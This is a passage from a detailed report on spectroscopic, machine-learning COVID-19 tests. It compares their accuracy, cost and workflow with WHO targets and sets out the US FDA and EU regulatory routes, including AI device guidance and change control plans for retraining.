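*COVID-19 Point-of-Care Diagnostics That Satisfy Global Target Product Profiles* (Ghaffari, Meurant and Ardakani, 2021) gives the preferred specificity as at least 99%, but WHO's database gives it as above 97%. The database still lists version 1.0, from September 2020, as active, and no later version appears to have replaced it. WHO's draft specification for antigen tests, *SARS-CoV-2 antigen rapid diagnostic tests for professional use and self-testing* (2023), covers the evidence manufacturers should submit. For example, it recommends that at least a fifth of the positive samples contain little virus (a Ct value above 30).

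At 5% prevalence, a test that only just met WHO's minimum would have a PPV of 58%. In the spectroscopic studies that recruited everyone through the same testing service, specificity was well below that minimum, at 73% for the Montreal saliva test and 64% for the Finnish swabs. Kitane's infrared test exceeded the minimums for both sensitivity and specificity, but it is hard to use outside a laboratory because it requires RNA extraction. The terahertz breath test in Brazil narrowly missed the minimum specificity, at 96.0%. The Singapore SERS breathalyser may have met it, but was evaluated in a case-control study.

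Tests face obstacles besides accuracy. The WHO profile covers only swabs, nasal washes, sputum and saliva, so serum tests and finger scans fall outside it. Any equipment must also withstand 12 months of storage at 4 to 30 °C and short periods above 40 °C. Spectrometer makers would need to show that the optics stay aligned under those conditions.

### Speed, cost, equipment and staff

| Test | Time to result | Cost per test | Equipment | Operator |
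|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory PCR | 1 to 3 days | About $75 to $100 | Laboratory | Laboratory staff |
| Rapid molecular test | About 5 to 30 minutes | Usually more than an antigen test | Small instrument and cartridges | Trained clinic staff |
| Antigen test | 15 to 30 minutes | About $5 to $50 | None | Clinic staff or the patient |
| Montreal liquid-saliva test | At least 36 minutes, including the centrifuge | No published figure | Centrifuge and a microwave-sized instrument on a cart | Staff who can spin and pipette saliva |
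| New Jersey finger scan | About 1 minute of laser exposure | No published figure | Laser scanner | Clinic staff |

The saliva test could barely meet WHO's 40-minute limit, because the patient also has to rinse and wait for saliva to build up. Clinics can centrifuge many samples at once, but each measurement takes 6 minutes, so one instrument can test at most ten people an hour. The UK breath-test profile specifies more than 22 people an hour, no centrifuge and no more than 1% invalid results. About a quarter of the saliva samples and 4% of the finger scans failed the quality check.

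Ember and colleagues say that their instrument costs a fifth as much as a commercial Raman microscope, but they don't give a price per test. Even without reagents, a test has equipment and staff costs. Suppose, for illustration, that an instrument costs $50,000, needs $5,000 of maintenance a year and lasts five years. At 20 tests a day on 250 days a year, the equipment costs $3 per test. At two tests a day, it costs $30. Fifteen minutes of staff time at $30 an hour adds $7.50. A spectrometer would therefore suit a busy clinic better than a village health post, which does few tests and can use antigen strips without buying an instrument.

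### How the result should reach a clinician

Showing a doctor the model's raw score would be risky, because a score of 0.7 looks like a 70% chance of infection. It means that only if the maker has checked the scores against actual infection rates, and only where prevalence is similar to that in the check.

A single threshold hides how uncertain some results are. In the invented example of 300 people from the first section, a maker could use two thresholds instead:

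- Of the 79 people who score 0.7 or more, 75 are infected. The software reports "positive".
- Of the 143 people who score below 0.3, 3 are infected. The software reports "negative".
- The other 78 people, 22 of them infected, receive "uncertain" and a PCR test.

This gives three quarters of the people much more reliable answers. "No result" should be a separate category for a bad spectrum or a failed control, because the measurement should then be repeated. The report should give the reason, along with the predictive value at the clinic's current prevalence.

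The doctor then has to combine the result with the patient's symptoms and contacts. These determine the pre-test probability, the chance of COVID-19 before the test. Converting it to odds, p / (1 − p), makes the calculation simple:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative one. For the Montreal test at the clinic, these are 2.5 and 0.44. If a patient with a fever and an infected partner has a 50% chance of COVID-19, a positive result raises it to 72% and a negative result lowers it to 30%, so neither result is enough to confirm or rule out the disease. With the antigen test, the probabilities are 99% and 23%.

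This calculation can count the same evidence twice. At the Montreal clinic, symptoms alone would probably separate infected from uninfected visitors about as well as the Raman model did. If the spectrum largely reflects the effects of a cough, a doctor who has already taken the cough into account shouldn't also apply the full likelihood ratio of 2.5. Makers should therefore measure likelihood ratios separately for people with and without symptoms, or include symptoms in the locked model and tell doctors they have done so.

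### Over-reliance on automated results

Doctors may also trust an automated result too much (automation bias). Spectroscopy seems especially vulnerable because nobody can check the result by eye. *Point-of-Care No-Specimen Diagnostic Platform Using Machine Learning and Raman Spectroscopy*, the finger-scan study, acknowledges that looking at the spectra doesn't reliably separate positive from negative. According to the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't consistently help and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice, so highlighting a few Raman bands on the screen could make a false positive more convincing.

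*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both the benefit and the danger of AI advice. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, with or without suggestions from an AI assistant. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. This difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Since doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, agreeing with a wrong suggestion is often not over-reliance, because the same cases can mislead both doctors and software.

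Clinicians' reliance on AI advice varied widely in other studies. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so the figures may not apply to routine practice.

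The closest parallel to a spectrum may be the electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity that software often interprets. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted the software's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

None of these experiments involved a spectroscopic COVID-19 test, so developers would have to measure the effect themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often the result led clinicians to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one.

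### Why accuracy does not show patient benefit

A correct test result helps a patient only if it arrives in time and changes what someone does in a way that improves the outcome. A real gain in accuracy can therefore have little effect on health. Suppose a new test's sensitivity is 10 percentage points higher than the current test's. Among 10,000 patients at 5% prevalence, it would find 50 more infections. If a fifth of those 50 patients qualify for antiviral drugs, and the drugs prevent one hospital admission for every 50 patients treated (both figures are invented for illustration), the new test would prevent 0.2 admissions per 10,000 patients tested.

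A spectroscopic COVID-19 test might save some PCR tests but prompt additional ones to investigate false positives. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) similarly reports that AI help in finding collapsed lungs redirected CT scans instead of reducing their use.

WHO's 2023 draft treats clinical utility, meaning whether using a test helps, as a matter for separate studies. In a trial of clinical impact, researchers could randomly assign clinics, or weeks at each clinic, to the spectroscopic test or to the best available rapid test. Comparing it with slow laboratory PCR alone would make almost any rapid test look useful. The researchers would measure:

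- the time from arrival to a decision about isolation or treatment
- infections passed on to other patients, staff or household members
- antiviral treatment started in time, and unnecessary antibiotics
- days that uninfected people spent in isolation
- further tests, staff time and total cost
- hospital admissions and deaths, if the trial is large enough.

Ghaffari and colleagues cite COV-19POC, a controlled but non-randomised study of the clinical impact of rapid molecular tests on hospital patients with suspected COVID-19.

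### The argument about new outbreaks

Supporters argue that spectroscopy would be most valuable at the start of the next pandemic, because a spectrometer already in a clinic would need only a new model instead of new reagents. The finger-scan team proposes updating the software on its devices remotely, and Ember and colleagues make a similar case for their saliva instrument.

However, spectroscopy could hardly have been the first test for COVID-19, because another test has to identify the infected people whose spectra train the model. In 2020, PCR was soon available to do this. A timeline from WHO (2021) shows that the viral genome became public on 11 January, the first PCR protocol followed on 13 January, and WHO began sending out test kits on 2 February.

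Collecting enough patients takes much longer. The Montreal group found 37 infected people at its clinic in about five months and estimates that it needs 150 for each virus. At that rate, one clinic would need about 20 months, and ten similar clinics would need about two. The earliest confirmed patients are also likely to be severely ill, which would make a model look more accurate than it would be for mild cases. Prevalence is also low at first, and if one person in 1,000 is infected, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity gives about 110 false positives for every true positive.

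The finger-scan team hopes eventually to predict the Raman signature of a future virus and recognise infections before anyone sequences the virus. That seems very unlikely to work for a test that depends on the body's response, because a virus's structure doesn't show how patients' blood or saliva will change.

The case for spectroscopy is stronger a few months into an outbreak. WHO first listed a COVID-19 antigen test for emergency use in September 2020, about eight months after the first PCR protocol, and laboratories ran short of PCR reagents in the meantime. The Chengdu group collected serum from 63 confirmed patients between February and May 2020, so a coordinated network could plausibly have trained a triage model before antigen tests became common. To be ready for the next outbreak, clinics would need standardised instruments already in routine use for influenza or RSV, and stored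 spectra from patients with those infections as controls.

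## Authorisation in the United States

The FDA regulates diagnostic tests as medical devices, and a company generally needs its authorisation before selling one. In December 2026, the maker of a spectroscopic COVID-19 test would probably have to use the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA authorised hundreds of COVID-19 tests through its emergency route, which closes on 26 December.

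### How the intended use sets the route

The FDA judges a device against its maker's statement of intended use. A maker might write that trained clinic staff will use its test to help diagnose COVID-19 in people who have had symptoms for up to five days. If the statement didn't mention symptoms, the device would become a screening test, and the maker would need extra evidence from people who feel well.

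The claim made for a test also has to match what it measures. A manufacturer that claims its device "detects SARS-CoV-2" has to show that the signal comes from the virus, which most of the spectroscopic studies can't do. A claim to identify people who probably have COVID-19 could be based on the body's response instead, but it would make the device less like the tests the FDA has already authorised.

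A saliva test and a finger scan fall into different legal categories even if they use the same laser and classifier. US rules define an in vitro diagnostic as a product for examining specimens taken from the human body. A finger scan takes no specimen, so it is an ordinary medical device.

| | Saliva test | Finger scan |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety concerns | Wrong results, and infectious samples | Wrong results, laser light on skin and eyes, heat, and electric shock |
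| Rules for studies before authorisation | Exempt from most investigational device rules if PCR confirms the results | Not exempt, because the laser puts energy into the body |
| Federal laboratory rules (CLIA) | Apply | Don't apply, because there is no specimen |
| Use as one laboratory's own test | Possible | Not possible |
| Adding virus to samples to find a detection limit | Possible, but uninformative for a host signal | Impossible |

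The finger scan isn't subject to the laboratory rules, so it would be easier to introduce at a clinic. However, its maker has to show that the light is safe and that skin colour, temperature and calluses don't affect the result.

### 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval

A 510(k) submission is the usual route for devices of moderate risk. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker spends answering its questions.

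COVID-19 tests on the market could serve as predicates for a new PCR or antigen test. The FDA granted De Novo requests for a PCR panel, the BioFire RP2.1, in 2021 and for an antigen test, the Sofia 2 SARS Antigen+, in 2023. Both detect parts of the virus. A Raman test that detects a host response would raise questions that don't arise for either, such as whether influenza causes the same changes in saliva, so a 510(k) for it would probably fail. A SERS test shown to capture viral protein would have a better chance.

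In a De Novo request, the maker asks the FDA to create a category for a device that has no predicate. The FDA aims to decide within 150 days. If it agrees, it writes special controls, which are requirements for every device in the new category. Later makers can then use the first device as a predicate. For example, panels that detect emerging and common respiratory pathogens are in class II, the moderate-risk class, with special controls. This classification dates from November 2017, though the FDA (2025) published the order in August 2025.

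The special controls for SARS-CoV-2 tests follow a similar pattern. In outline, the maker must:

- state what the test detects, in which specimens, in whom and where
- use a swab or other collection device that the FDA has cleared or exempted, or include it in the submission
- document the detection limit, the strains detected, cross-reactivity, interference, specimen stability and reproducibility
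- report a clinical study in the intended population
- explain in the labelling how to interpret results and what the test's limits are.

These controls apply to tests for the virus's genetic material or proteins, so they would not cover a host-response test. The FDA would have to write new controls, which would probably require evidence about other infections and about differences between instruments.

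Premarket approval is for devices with the highest risk. The maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate, and the FDA usually inspects the manufacturing. A COVID-19 test is unlikely to need this route if doctors can confirm its results by PCR. The maker would have a weaker case for De Novo if it wanted doctors to decide treatment from the test result alone.

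### The end of emergency use for COVID-19 tests

An emergency use authorisation (EUA) lets a company sell an unapproved product during a declared emergency. The evidence need only show that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. According to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, there must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative. That was easy to argue in 2020 but is hard now that fully authorised PCR and antigen tests are on sale.

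The public health emergency expired in May 2023, but EUAs depend on three separate declarations that remained in force. The FDA was still announcing COVID-19 authorisations in January 2026, in the notice *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability*. On 29 June 2026, the US health secretary determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use of COVID-19 tests, respirators or other medical devices. According to Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026), all three declarations end on 26 December, 180 days after that decision. The first covered in vitro tests such as a saliva test, and the third would probably have covered a finger scan.

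On 5 December the FDA can still legally issue an EUA for a new COVID-19 test, but the authorisation would lapse three weeks after that date. The FDA's *FAQs on Testing for SARS-CoV-2* give breath tests as an example of the novel technologies it would prioritise. The FDA doesn't intend to object if a maker keeps selling a device with an EUA after the lapse, provided the agency accepted a full marketing submission for it beforehand and hasn't yet ruled on it. A company starting now would need both the EUA and an accepted submission within three weeks, so the emergency route is effectively closed.

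The FDA still uses EUAs for other diseases. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that Roche had received one for a single-swab test for syphilis, herpes and mpox. A future pandemic would need a new declaration. In September 2025, the FDA published the factors it would weigh before letting makers offer unauthorised tests in such an emergency. These include the need for testing, according to the law firm Akin.

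### Four precedents

Four earlier devices show how the FDA has handled unusual measurements and trained classifiers.

| Device | What it measures | Route | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITEK MS | Masses of proteins from cultured microbes | De Novo, 2013 | 93.6% of 7,068 microbial samples identified correctly |
| InspectIR | Five types of molecule in breath | EUA, 2022 | 2,409 people; sensitivity 91.2%, specificity 99.3% |
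| DermaSensor | Light scattered by a suspicious skin lesion | De Novo, 2024 | 1,579 lesions; sensitivity 95.5%, specificity 20.7% |
| TriVerity | 29 messenger RNAs in blood | 510(k), 2025 | 1,222 emergency patients; AUC 0.83 for bacterial and 0.91 for viral infection |

VITEK MS, which identifies a microbe's species by comparing its mass spectrum with a library, is the most encouraging precedent for spectral fingerprinting. After the FDA created a device category for such systems, Bruker obtained 510(k) clearance for a competing system within months. But laboratories first grow the microbe into a colony of millions of nearly identical cells, so the system does not have to detect a trace of virus in saliva. Sequencing can also confirm each colony's identity.

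InspectIR is the closest match for COVID-19, and its trial is the large breath study mentioned earlier, which used gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. The FDA accepted a chemical signal that didn't come from viral RNA or protein, so using a host signal doesn't rule out authorisation by itself. About 4.2% of the participants, or roughly 100 people, were infected, which gives the sensitivity a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. At that prevalence, the PPV is about 85%. The FDA told users to treat positive results as presumptive and confirm them with a molecular test. InspectIR got its EUA without having to meet the higher standard of a De Novo request, and an EUA for COVID-19 can't last beyond 26 December.

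DermaSensor shows that the accuracy the FDA will accept depends on a device's intended use. The device missed about 10 of 224 cancers, but gave a positive result for nearly 1,100 of the 1,355 benign lesions. This many false positives can be tolerable when a family doctor already suspects a lesion and is deciding whether to refer the patient to a specialist, but a COVID-19 test with a specificity of 21% would be useless. The FDA also required more testing after launch in groups that were under-represented in the trial, including people with darker skin, and would probably require the same of a finger scan. DermaSensor uses light and a trained algorithm, but it measures light scattered at an unchanged wavelength, which depends on the structure of cells and not on molecular vibrations.

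TriVerity is the strongest precedent for a host-response test. Its classifier combines the activity of 29 human genes into separate scores for bacterial infection, viral infection and severe illness. It doesn't identify the virus. The maker of a spectroscopic test could make a similarly modest claim, such as that the test helps doctors decide whether an infection is viral, and leave PCR to identify SARS-CoV-2. The maker would still need a trial as good as TriVerity's. Because TriVerity measures 29 known RNA molecules, its developers could test each measurement separately, which is much harder with overlapping Raman bands.

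No Raman or infrared test that recognises COVID-19, or any other infection, from a broad spectrum of a patient's sample appears to have FDA authorisation. A narrower kind of infrared test has been on the US market for years to diagnose *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. The patient swallows urea containing carbon-13. If the bacterium is present, its enzyme breaks down the urea, and the patient exhales carbon dioxide with extra carbon-13. This heavier carbon dioxide vibrates at a slightly lower frequency, so an infrared instrument can detect it. The test works because it measures one known molecule produced by a known reaction. The FDA therefore does not object to infrared light as such, and the harder task for a COVID-19 test is to show what its signal means.

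### The evidence the FDA expects

The most detailed recent account is FDA's *Validation of Certain In Vitro Diagnostic Devices for Emerging Pathogens* (2025), a draft guidance for tests during declared emergencies. According to RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs*, the agency has since finalised the guidance with fewer analytical tests, so the figures below may have changed. They are still a useful guide to what reviewers consider important, but a COVID-19 test outside an emergency would normally need more validation.

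| Evidence | Recommendation in the draft | Nearest equivalent for a host-response saliva test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection limit | Find the lowest virus concentration at which at least 19 of 20 samples are positive | Measure how detection varies with days since symptoms began and with Ct value |
| Variants | Compare a molecular test's targets with known sequences, then test circulating variants | Enrol patients infected with each major variant |
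| Cross-reactivity | Add other microbes to uninfected samples | Enrol patients with influenza, RSV and other infections |
| Interference | Add toothpaste, tobacco and mouth rinse to samples | The same, using saliva from infected and uninfected people |
| Fresh and frozen samples | At least 50 of each, with at least 95% positive agreement | The same, using patients' own samples |
| Handling errors | Change volume, temperature and humidity until results fail | The same |
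| Clinical agreement | At least 30 positive and 30 negative samples, compared with a highly sensitive test | The same |

The detection limit is the hardest requirement to apply to a host-response test. For PCR, a laboratory adds known, decreasing amounts of virus to uninfected saliva until the test no longer detects it. Virus in a tube triggers no host response, so a host-response test should stay negative however much the laboratory adds. Developers could instead mix saliva from infected and uninfected people in different proportions to see how far the signal can weaken before the result changes, but the answer would depend on whose saliva they used.

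Cross-reactivity experiments have a similar weakness. The FDA suggests adding at least a million bacteria per millilitre. A bacterium weighs about 1 picogram, so a million weigh about 1 microgram, a thousandth as much as the protein already in a millilitre of saliva. A Raman test would probably pass because it would not detect them, yet still give false positives in patients with a real throat infection.

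The draft may not cover host-response tests. It applies to tests intended to detect a pathogen, and the FDA excludes tests of antibodies and other adaptive immune responses because doctors don't generally use them to diagnose a current infection. A Raman model that relied mainly on antibodies would therefore fall outside the draft, but it is less clear whether one that relied on early inflammation would. The FDA says it may request technology-specific studies for innovative tests, so a maker should agree on substitute studies with the agency before starting.

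For the experiments on handling errors, the FDA also suggests running a test at 40 °C and 95% humidity, and at 5 °C and 5% humidity. Those conditions would be difficult for a method that dries a drop of saliva before measuring it. The draft's example of a volume error is 5 or 20 microlitres instead of 10, the volume the Montreal group used. The maker of a test without reagents can skip studies of reagent shelf life, although a SERS maker would have to show how long its metal surfaces last. Any new instrument also needs validated software, cybersecurity, electrical safety and resistance to electromagnetic interference.

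The FDA assesses a test's clinical accuracy by comparing its results with PCR. Because PCR can itself be wrong, the agency uses the terms positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity, though the calculations are the same. During the pandemic, it generally expected molecular tests to reach at least 95% on both measures. It expected antigen tests to reach at least 80% positive agreement and 95% negative agreement, and sometimes accepted lower positive agreement with safeguards such as repeat testing. It wanted negative agreement of at least 98% for screening people without symptoms.

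Among clinic visitors, the Montreal saliva test would have missed both targets for antigen tests. The finger scan would have missed the negative agreement target in its later patients. Kitane's infrared test and the Brazilian breath test exceeded both targets, though not in an independent trial.

Thirty infected people is also a very small sample. If a test finds 24 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The FDA describes a molecular COVID-19 test that had found 12 of 12 infections when its maker submitted it. The agency asked for results on 12 more, of which the test found only 5. Its sensitivity fell to 71% (17 of 24), and the maker withdrew its request. Outside an emergency, the agency generally expects a study to enrol everyone who fits the test's intended use until at least 50 are positive. A maker of a spectroscopic test would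 be wise to plan for the larger numbers calculated earlier, since a classifier can fail in more ways than a PCR test.

An ordinary submission also needs a reproducibility study across sites, operators, days and production batches. The ten-instrument experiment described earlier would provide much of the data for it.

### Tests run in a single laboratory

A hospital laboratory can avoid the FDA's review by developing a test and using it only on samples it analyses itself. The agency had long claimed authority over these laboratory-developed tests but rarely used it. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in the same requirements that other diagnostic makers face. On 31 March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that such a test is a professional service and not a device. The FDA withdrew the rule that September.

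A laboratory with a Raman microscope could offer its own COVID-19 saliva test if it were certified for high-complexity testing under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory quality. CLIA requires the laboratory to establish the test's accuracy, precision, analytical sensitivity and specificity. It doesn't require it to prove that the test helps patients or run a trial at other sites. New York State has its own review for many laboratory-developed tests.

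The FDA still states that it generally expects COVID-19 tests to have an EUA or marketing authorisation before anyone offers them, a policy that dates from 2022, before the ruling. The court's reasoning suggests that the FDA couldn't enforce this policy against a laboratory's own test. But the case was about the 2024 rule, so this is uncertain, and a cautious laboratory would ask the agency first.

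This is the easiest legal route, but it loses much of spectroscopy's appeal. The laboratory can't sell the model or a finished kit to other clinics. Patients have to send their saliva to the laboratory, which adds transport time and may change the sample. A laboratory that can receive saliva can usually run PCR on it too. The route is most useful for gathering evidence, with every patient also having a PCR test.

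### CLIA waivers for use outside laboratories

Most doctors' offices, pharmacies and schools that offer testing have only a CLIA certificate of waiver, which limits them to simple tests with little risk of a wrong result. Before these sites can use a test, its maker must get FDA authorisation and also show that the test is simple enough and that untrained people get accurate results with it.

A simple test generally works on an unprocessed sample, needs no technical judgement and locks itself if a control fails. The Montreal liquid-saliva test would not qualify as simple as published, because staff have to centrifuge the saliva and pipette a measured drop. A cartridge that filtered the saliva and filled itself might solve this, but the maker would have to repeat the accuracy study with the cartridge.

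For emergency use, the FDA recommends a study at one or two US sites with four to six operators who have no laboratory training. Their only instructions are a one- or two-page sheet written for a reading age of about 12 or 13. Besides testing patients, each operator tests at least three weakly positive and three negative prepared samples without knowing which is which. At least 95% of the results should be correct. A waiver outside an emergency usually requires a larger study. The weakly positive samples are again a problem because a laboratory can't make them by adding virus, so the manufacturer would have to collect saliva from infected people who score just above the threshold.

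### Guidance on AI-enabled devices

Any spectroscopic test with a trained classifier would also come under the FDA's approach to AI, and a linear SVM would probably count as AI just as a neural network would. In January 2025 the agency published a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It applies to devices with at least one AI function and covers what makers should submit and how they should design, deploy and maintain the product (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The 67-page draft also addresses user interfaces, risks and data (Al-Faruque, 2025).

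The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months. Guidance isn't legally binding, but a maker that ignores it should expect questions. For a saliva test, reviewers would want to know who supplied the training and test spectra, whether the two sets were truly separate, how accuracy varies between groups of patients, and how the maker will detect any decline in performance after launch. Developers of most published COVID-19 models would have little to report on these points.

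### What a change control plan can cover

A manufacturer normally has to send the FDA a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining the classifier would usually be such a change. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make changes that the FDA has approved in advance without a new submission. The plan consists of a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

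The FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* calls it largely consistent with the 2023 draft, and RAPS (2024) notes a new section on tracking software versions. The FDA issued another version in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, this version applies to 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

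The plan must keep the device within its original intended use. The table lists the likely answer for several changes to a saliva test, though the FDA would decide each case.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining the same type of model on patients with a new variant | Probably, if the plan fixes the data requirements and pass mark |
| Moving the threshold within a stated range | Probably |
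| Replacing a laser with an equivalent part | Probably, with tests on stored patient samples |
| Switching from dried to liquid saliva | Unlikely, because the spectra and the sample preparation both change |
| Testing people without symptoms | No, because the intended use changes |
| Adding a result for influenza | No, because the intended use changes |

The FDA has to be able to judge in advance whether the protocol would stop a bad update, so a promise to retrain "whenever accuracy falls" would be too vague.

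### Retraining for a new variant

Suppose the FDA has authorised a saliva test with a sensitivity of 90%, and a new variant then spreads. In a hypothetical monitoring plan, ten clinics also give everyone a PCR test. The plan assumes that each clinic has similar figures to the Montreal clinic, with about seven infected people a month, or one in 15 of those tested.

1. The maker reviews the results after every 100 PCR-positive patients. If the saliva test has missed 17 or more of them, it investigates.
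2. Engineers check the daily controls and measure stored patient samples. If the instruments have drifted, they repair them and leave the model alone.
3. If the instruments are sound, the maker sequences the virus from the infected patients to find out whether the misses are concentrated in the new variant.
4. Developers retrain the model on the original spectra plus those from the latest 100 infected patients and the uninfected people tested at the same clinics. They then lock it.
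5. The clinics enrol new patients until 139 more are infected with the variant. The new model must detect at least 121 of them, which would put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at about 80%. Specificity must stay above a limit fixed in the plan, and accuracy on stored spectra from earlier variants mustn't fall by more than a stated amount.
6. The maker updates a few clinics first and runs both versions on the same spectra. If the new version performs worse against PCR, it restores the old one.
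7. The maker updates the remaining clinics, tells users what changed, and continues monitoring.

The alarm in step 1 works reasonably well. If sensitivity is still 90%, chance alone will trigger the alarm in about 2% of reviews. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, a review will catch the drop about 81% of the time. The maker couldn't save money by giving PCR tests only to people with positive saliva results, because it would never see the infections that the saliva test missed.

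The pass mark in step 5 is also fairly strict. A new model with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 90% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 85% about 30% of the time. If the model fails, developers must test any adjusted version on new patients rather than the same 139.

The finger-scan team and the Montreal group both suggest that new software could quickly adapt their instruments to new variants or diseases. Retraining a small model takes hours at most, and sending the update to a clinic may take minutes, but finding the patients takes far longer. Ten clinics like the one in Montreal would find about 74 infected people a month, so the first 100 would take about six weeks and the next 139 about eight. Sequencing, analysis and the first stage of release could add two or three weeks. The whole process would take about four months, by which time the variant may no longer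 be circulating.

Each update would also need about 3,550 PCR tests, which would cost roughly $270,000 to $360,000 at the CDC's figure of $75 to $100 per test. A change control plan would save the roughly three months or more that another 510(k) review takes, but not the time or money spent finding patients.

With 50 clinics, the maker could find the same number of infected people in about three weeks and finish the update in five or six weeks. Rapid updates therefore require a large monitoring network already in place. PCR tests are easier to keep current because their makers can compare the primers with a new variant's published sequence within hours, and most variants require no change to the test. The FDA recommends such a check every month.

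A new disease would be harder still, because a test for it would have a new intended use, which no existing change control plan could cover. Early in an outbreak, the FDA may accept prepared samples when too few patients are available, and until April 2020 it authorised some PCR tests that their makers had validated with synthetic RNA. But the maker of a host-response test would have to wait for real patients. A spectrometer already on the market for another clinical use would help, because the FDA recommends building emergency tests around such instruments and may not need to review the hardware again.

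## Authorisation in the European Union, Britain and elsewhere

An FDA authorisation doesn't let a maker sell its test in other markets, though the maker can reuse much of the evidence. In the European Union (EU), no central agency authorises diagnostic tests. The maker puts a CE mark on the product to declare that it complies with EU law. For all but the lowest-risk tests, a notified body must first check the maker's evidence and quality system. Notified bodies are mostly private certification companies that national authorities designate and supervise.

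The main EU law for a saliva, swab or serum test is the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022. It covers products that examine specimens outside the body. Member states use the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) to agree on how to interpret it. According to the MDCG's *Guidance on qualification of in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2024), a fingertip oximeter is an ordinary medical device because it takes no specimen. The New Jersey finger scan would therefore come under the Medical Devices Regulation, and US law similarly separates it from a saliva test.

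A spectrometer that only displays peaks is general laboratory equipment, which the IVDR doesn't cover. It becomes part of a diagnostic test when a company designs and sells it with software that reports a COVID-19 result.

### Risk classes and notified bodies

The IVDR has four risk classes, which depend on a test's intended purpose and on the harm that a wrong result could do.

| Class | Example | Who checks it before sale |
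|---|---|---|
| A | Specimen tube, or a laboratory instrument without its own diagnostic claim | The maker, unless the product is sterile |
| B | COVID-19 test for professional use | Notified body |
| C | COVID-19 self-test | Notified body |
| D | SARS-CoV-2 test for screening donors, or an HIV test | Notified body and, where one exists for that type of test, an EU reference laboratory |

Until 2025, official guidance put almost all SARS-CoV-2 tests in class D, which includes tests for infections that are both life-threatening and likely to spread widely. In the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Advice from the Medical Device Expert Panels* (2024), an expert panel found that the virus still spreads easily but, because most people now have some immunity, no longer causes life-threatening disease in the general population. MDCG changed its guidance in March 2025. Team-NB's *Considerations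 for conformity assessments done by (IVD) Notified Bodies* (2025), a position paper from the notified bodies' association, sets out the new classes. The guidance changed again in September 2026, but OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-16* describes only revisions about control materials.

A spectroscopic test that clinic staff use would probably be in class B. The expert panel judged that a wrong COVID-19 result rarely causes death or severe disability, and noted that the usual tests have high sensitivity. However, the Montreal saliva test missed nearly a third of infections among clinic visitors. If a manufacturer wanted doctors to rely on such a test alone when deciding on antiviral treatment for frail patients, a notified body could argue for class C.

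The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2526* (2025) explains that EU reference laboratories verify the performance of class D tests and examine batches before sale. COVID-19 tests no longer need these checks now that they are in a lower class. For class B and C tests, the notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews technical files for a sample of its products. It reviews the file of every test meant for patients to use themselves or for use outside a laboratory, so it would still review the file of a saliva test for clinics. COVID-19 tests could return to class D if a much more dangerous variant emerged.

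A hospital can avoid the notified body by making a test for its own use. But under the IVDR's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it can't transfer the test to another organisation or make it on an industrial scale. Unlike an American laboratory, it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. That would be difficult for COVID-19, because PCR and antigen tests with CE marks are widely available.

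### The three parts of performance evidence

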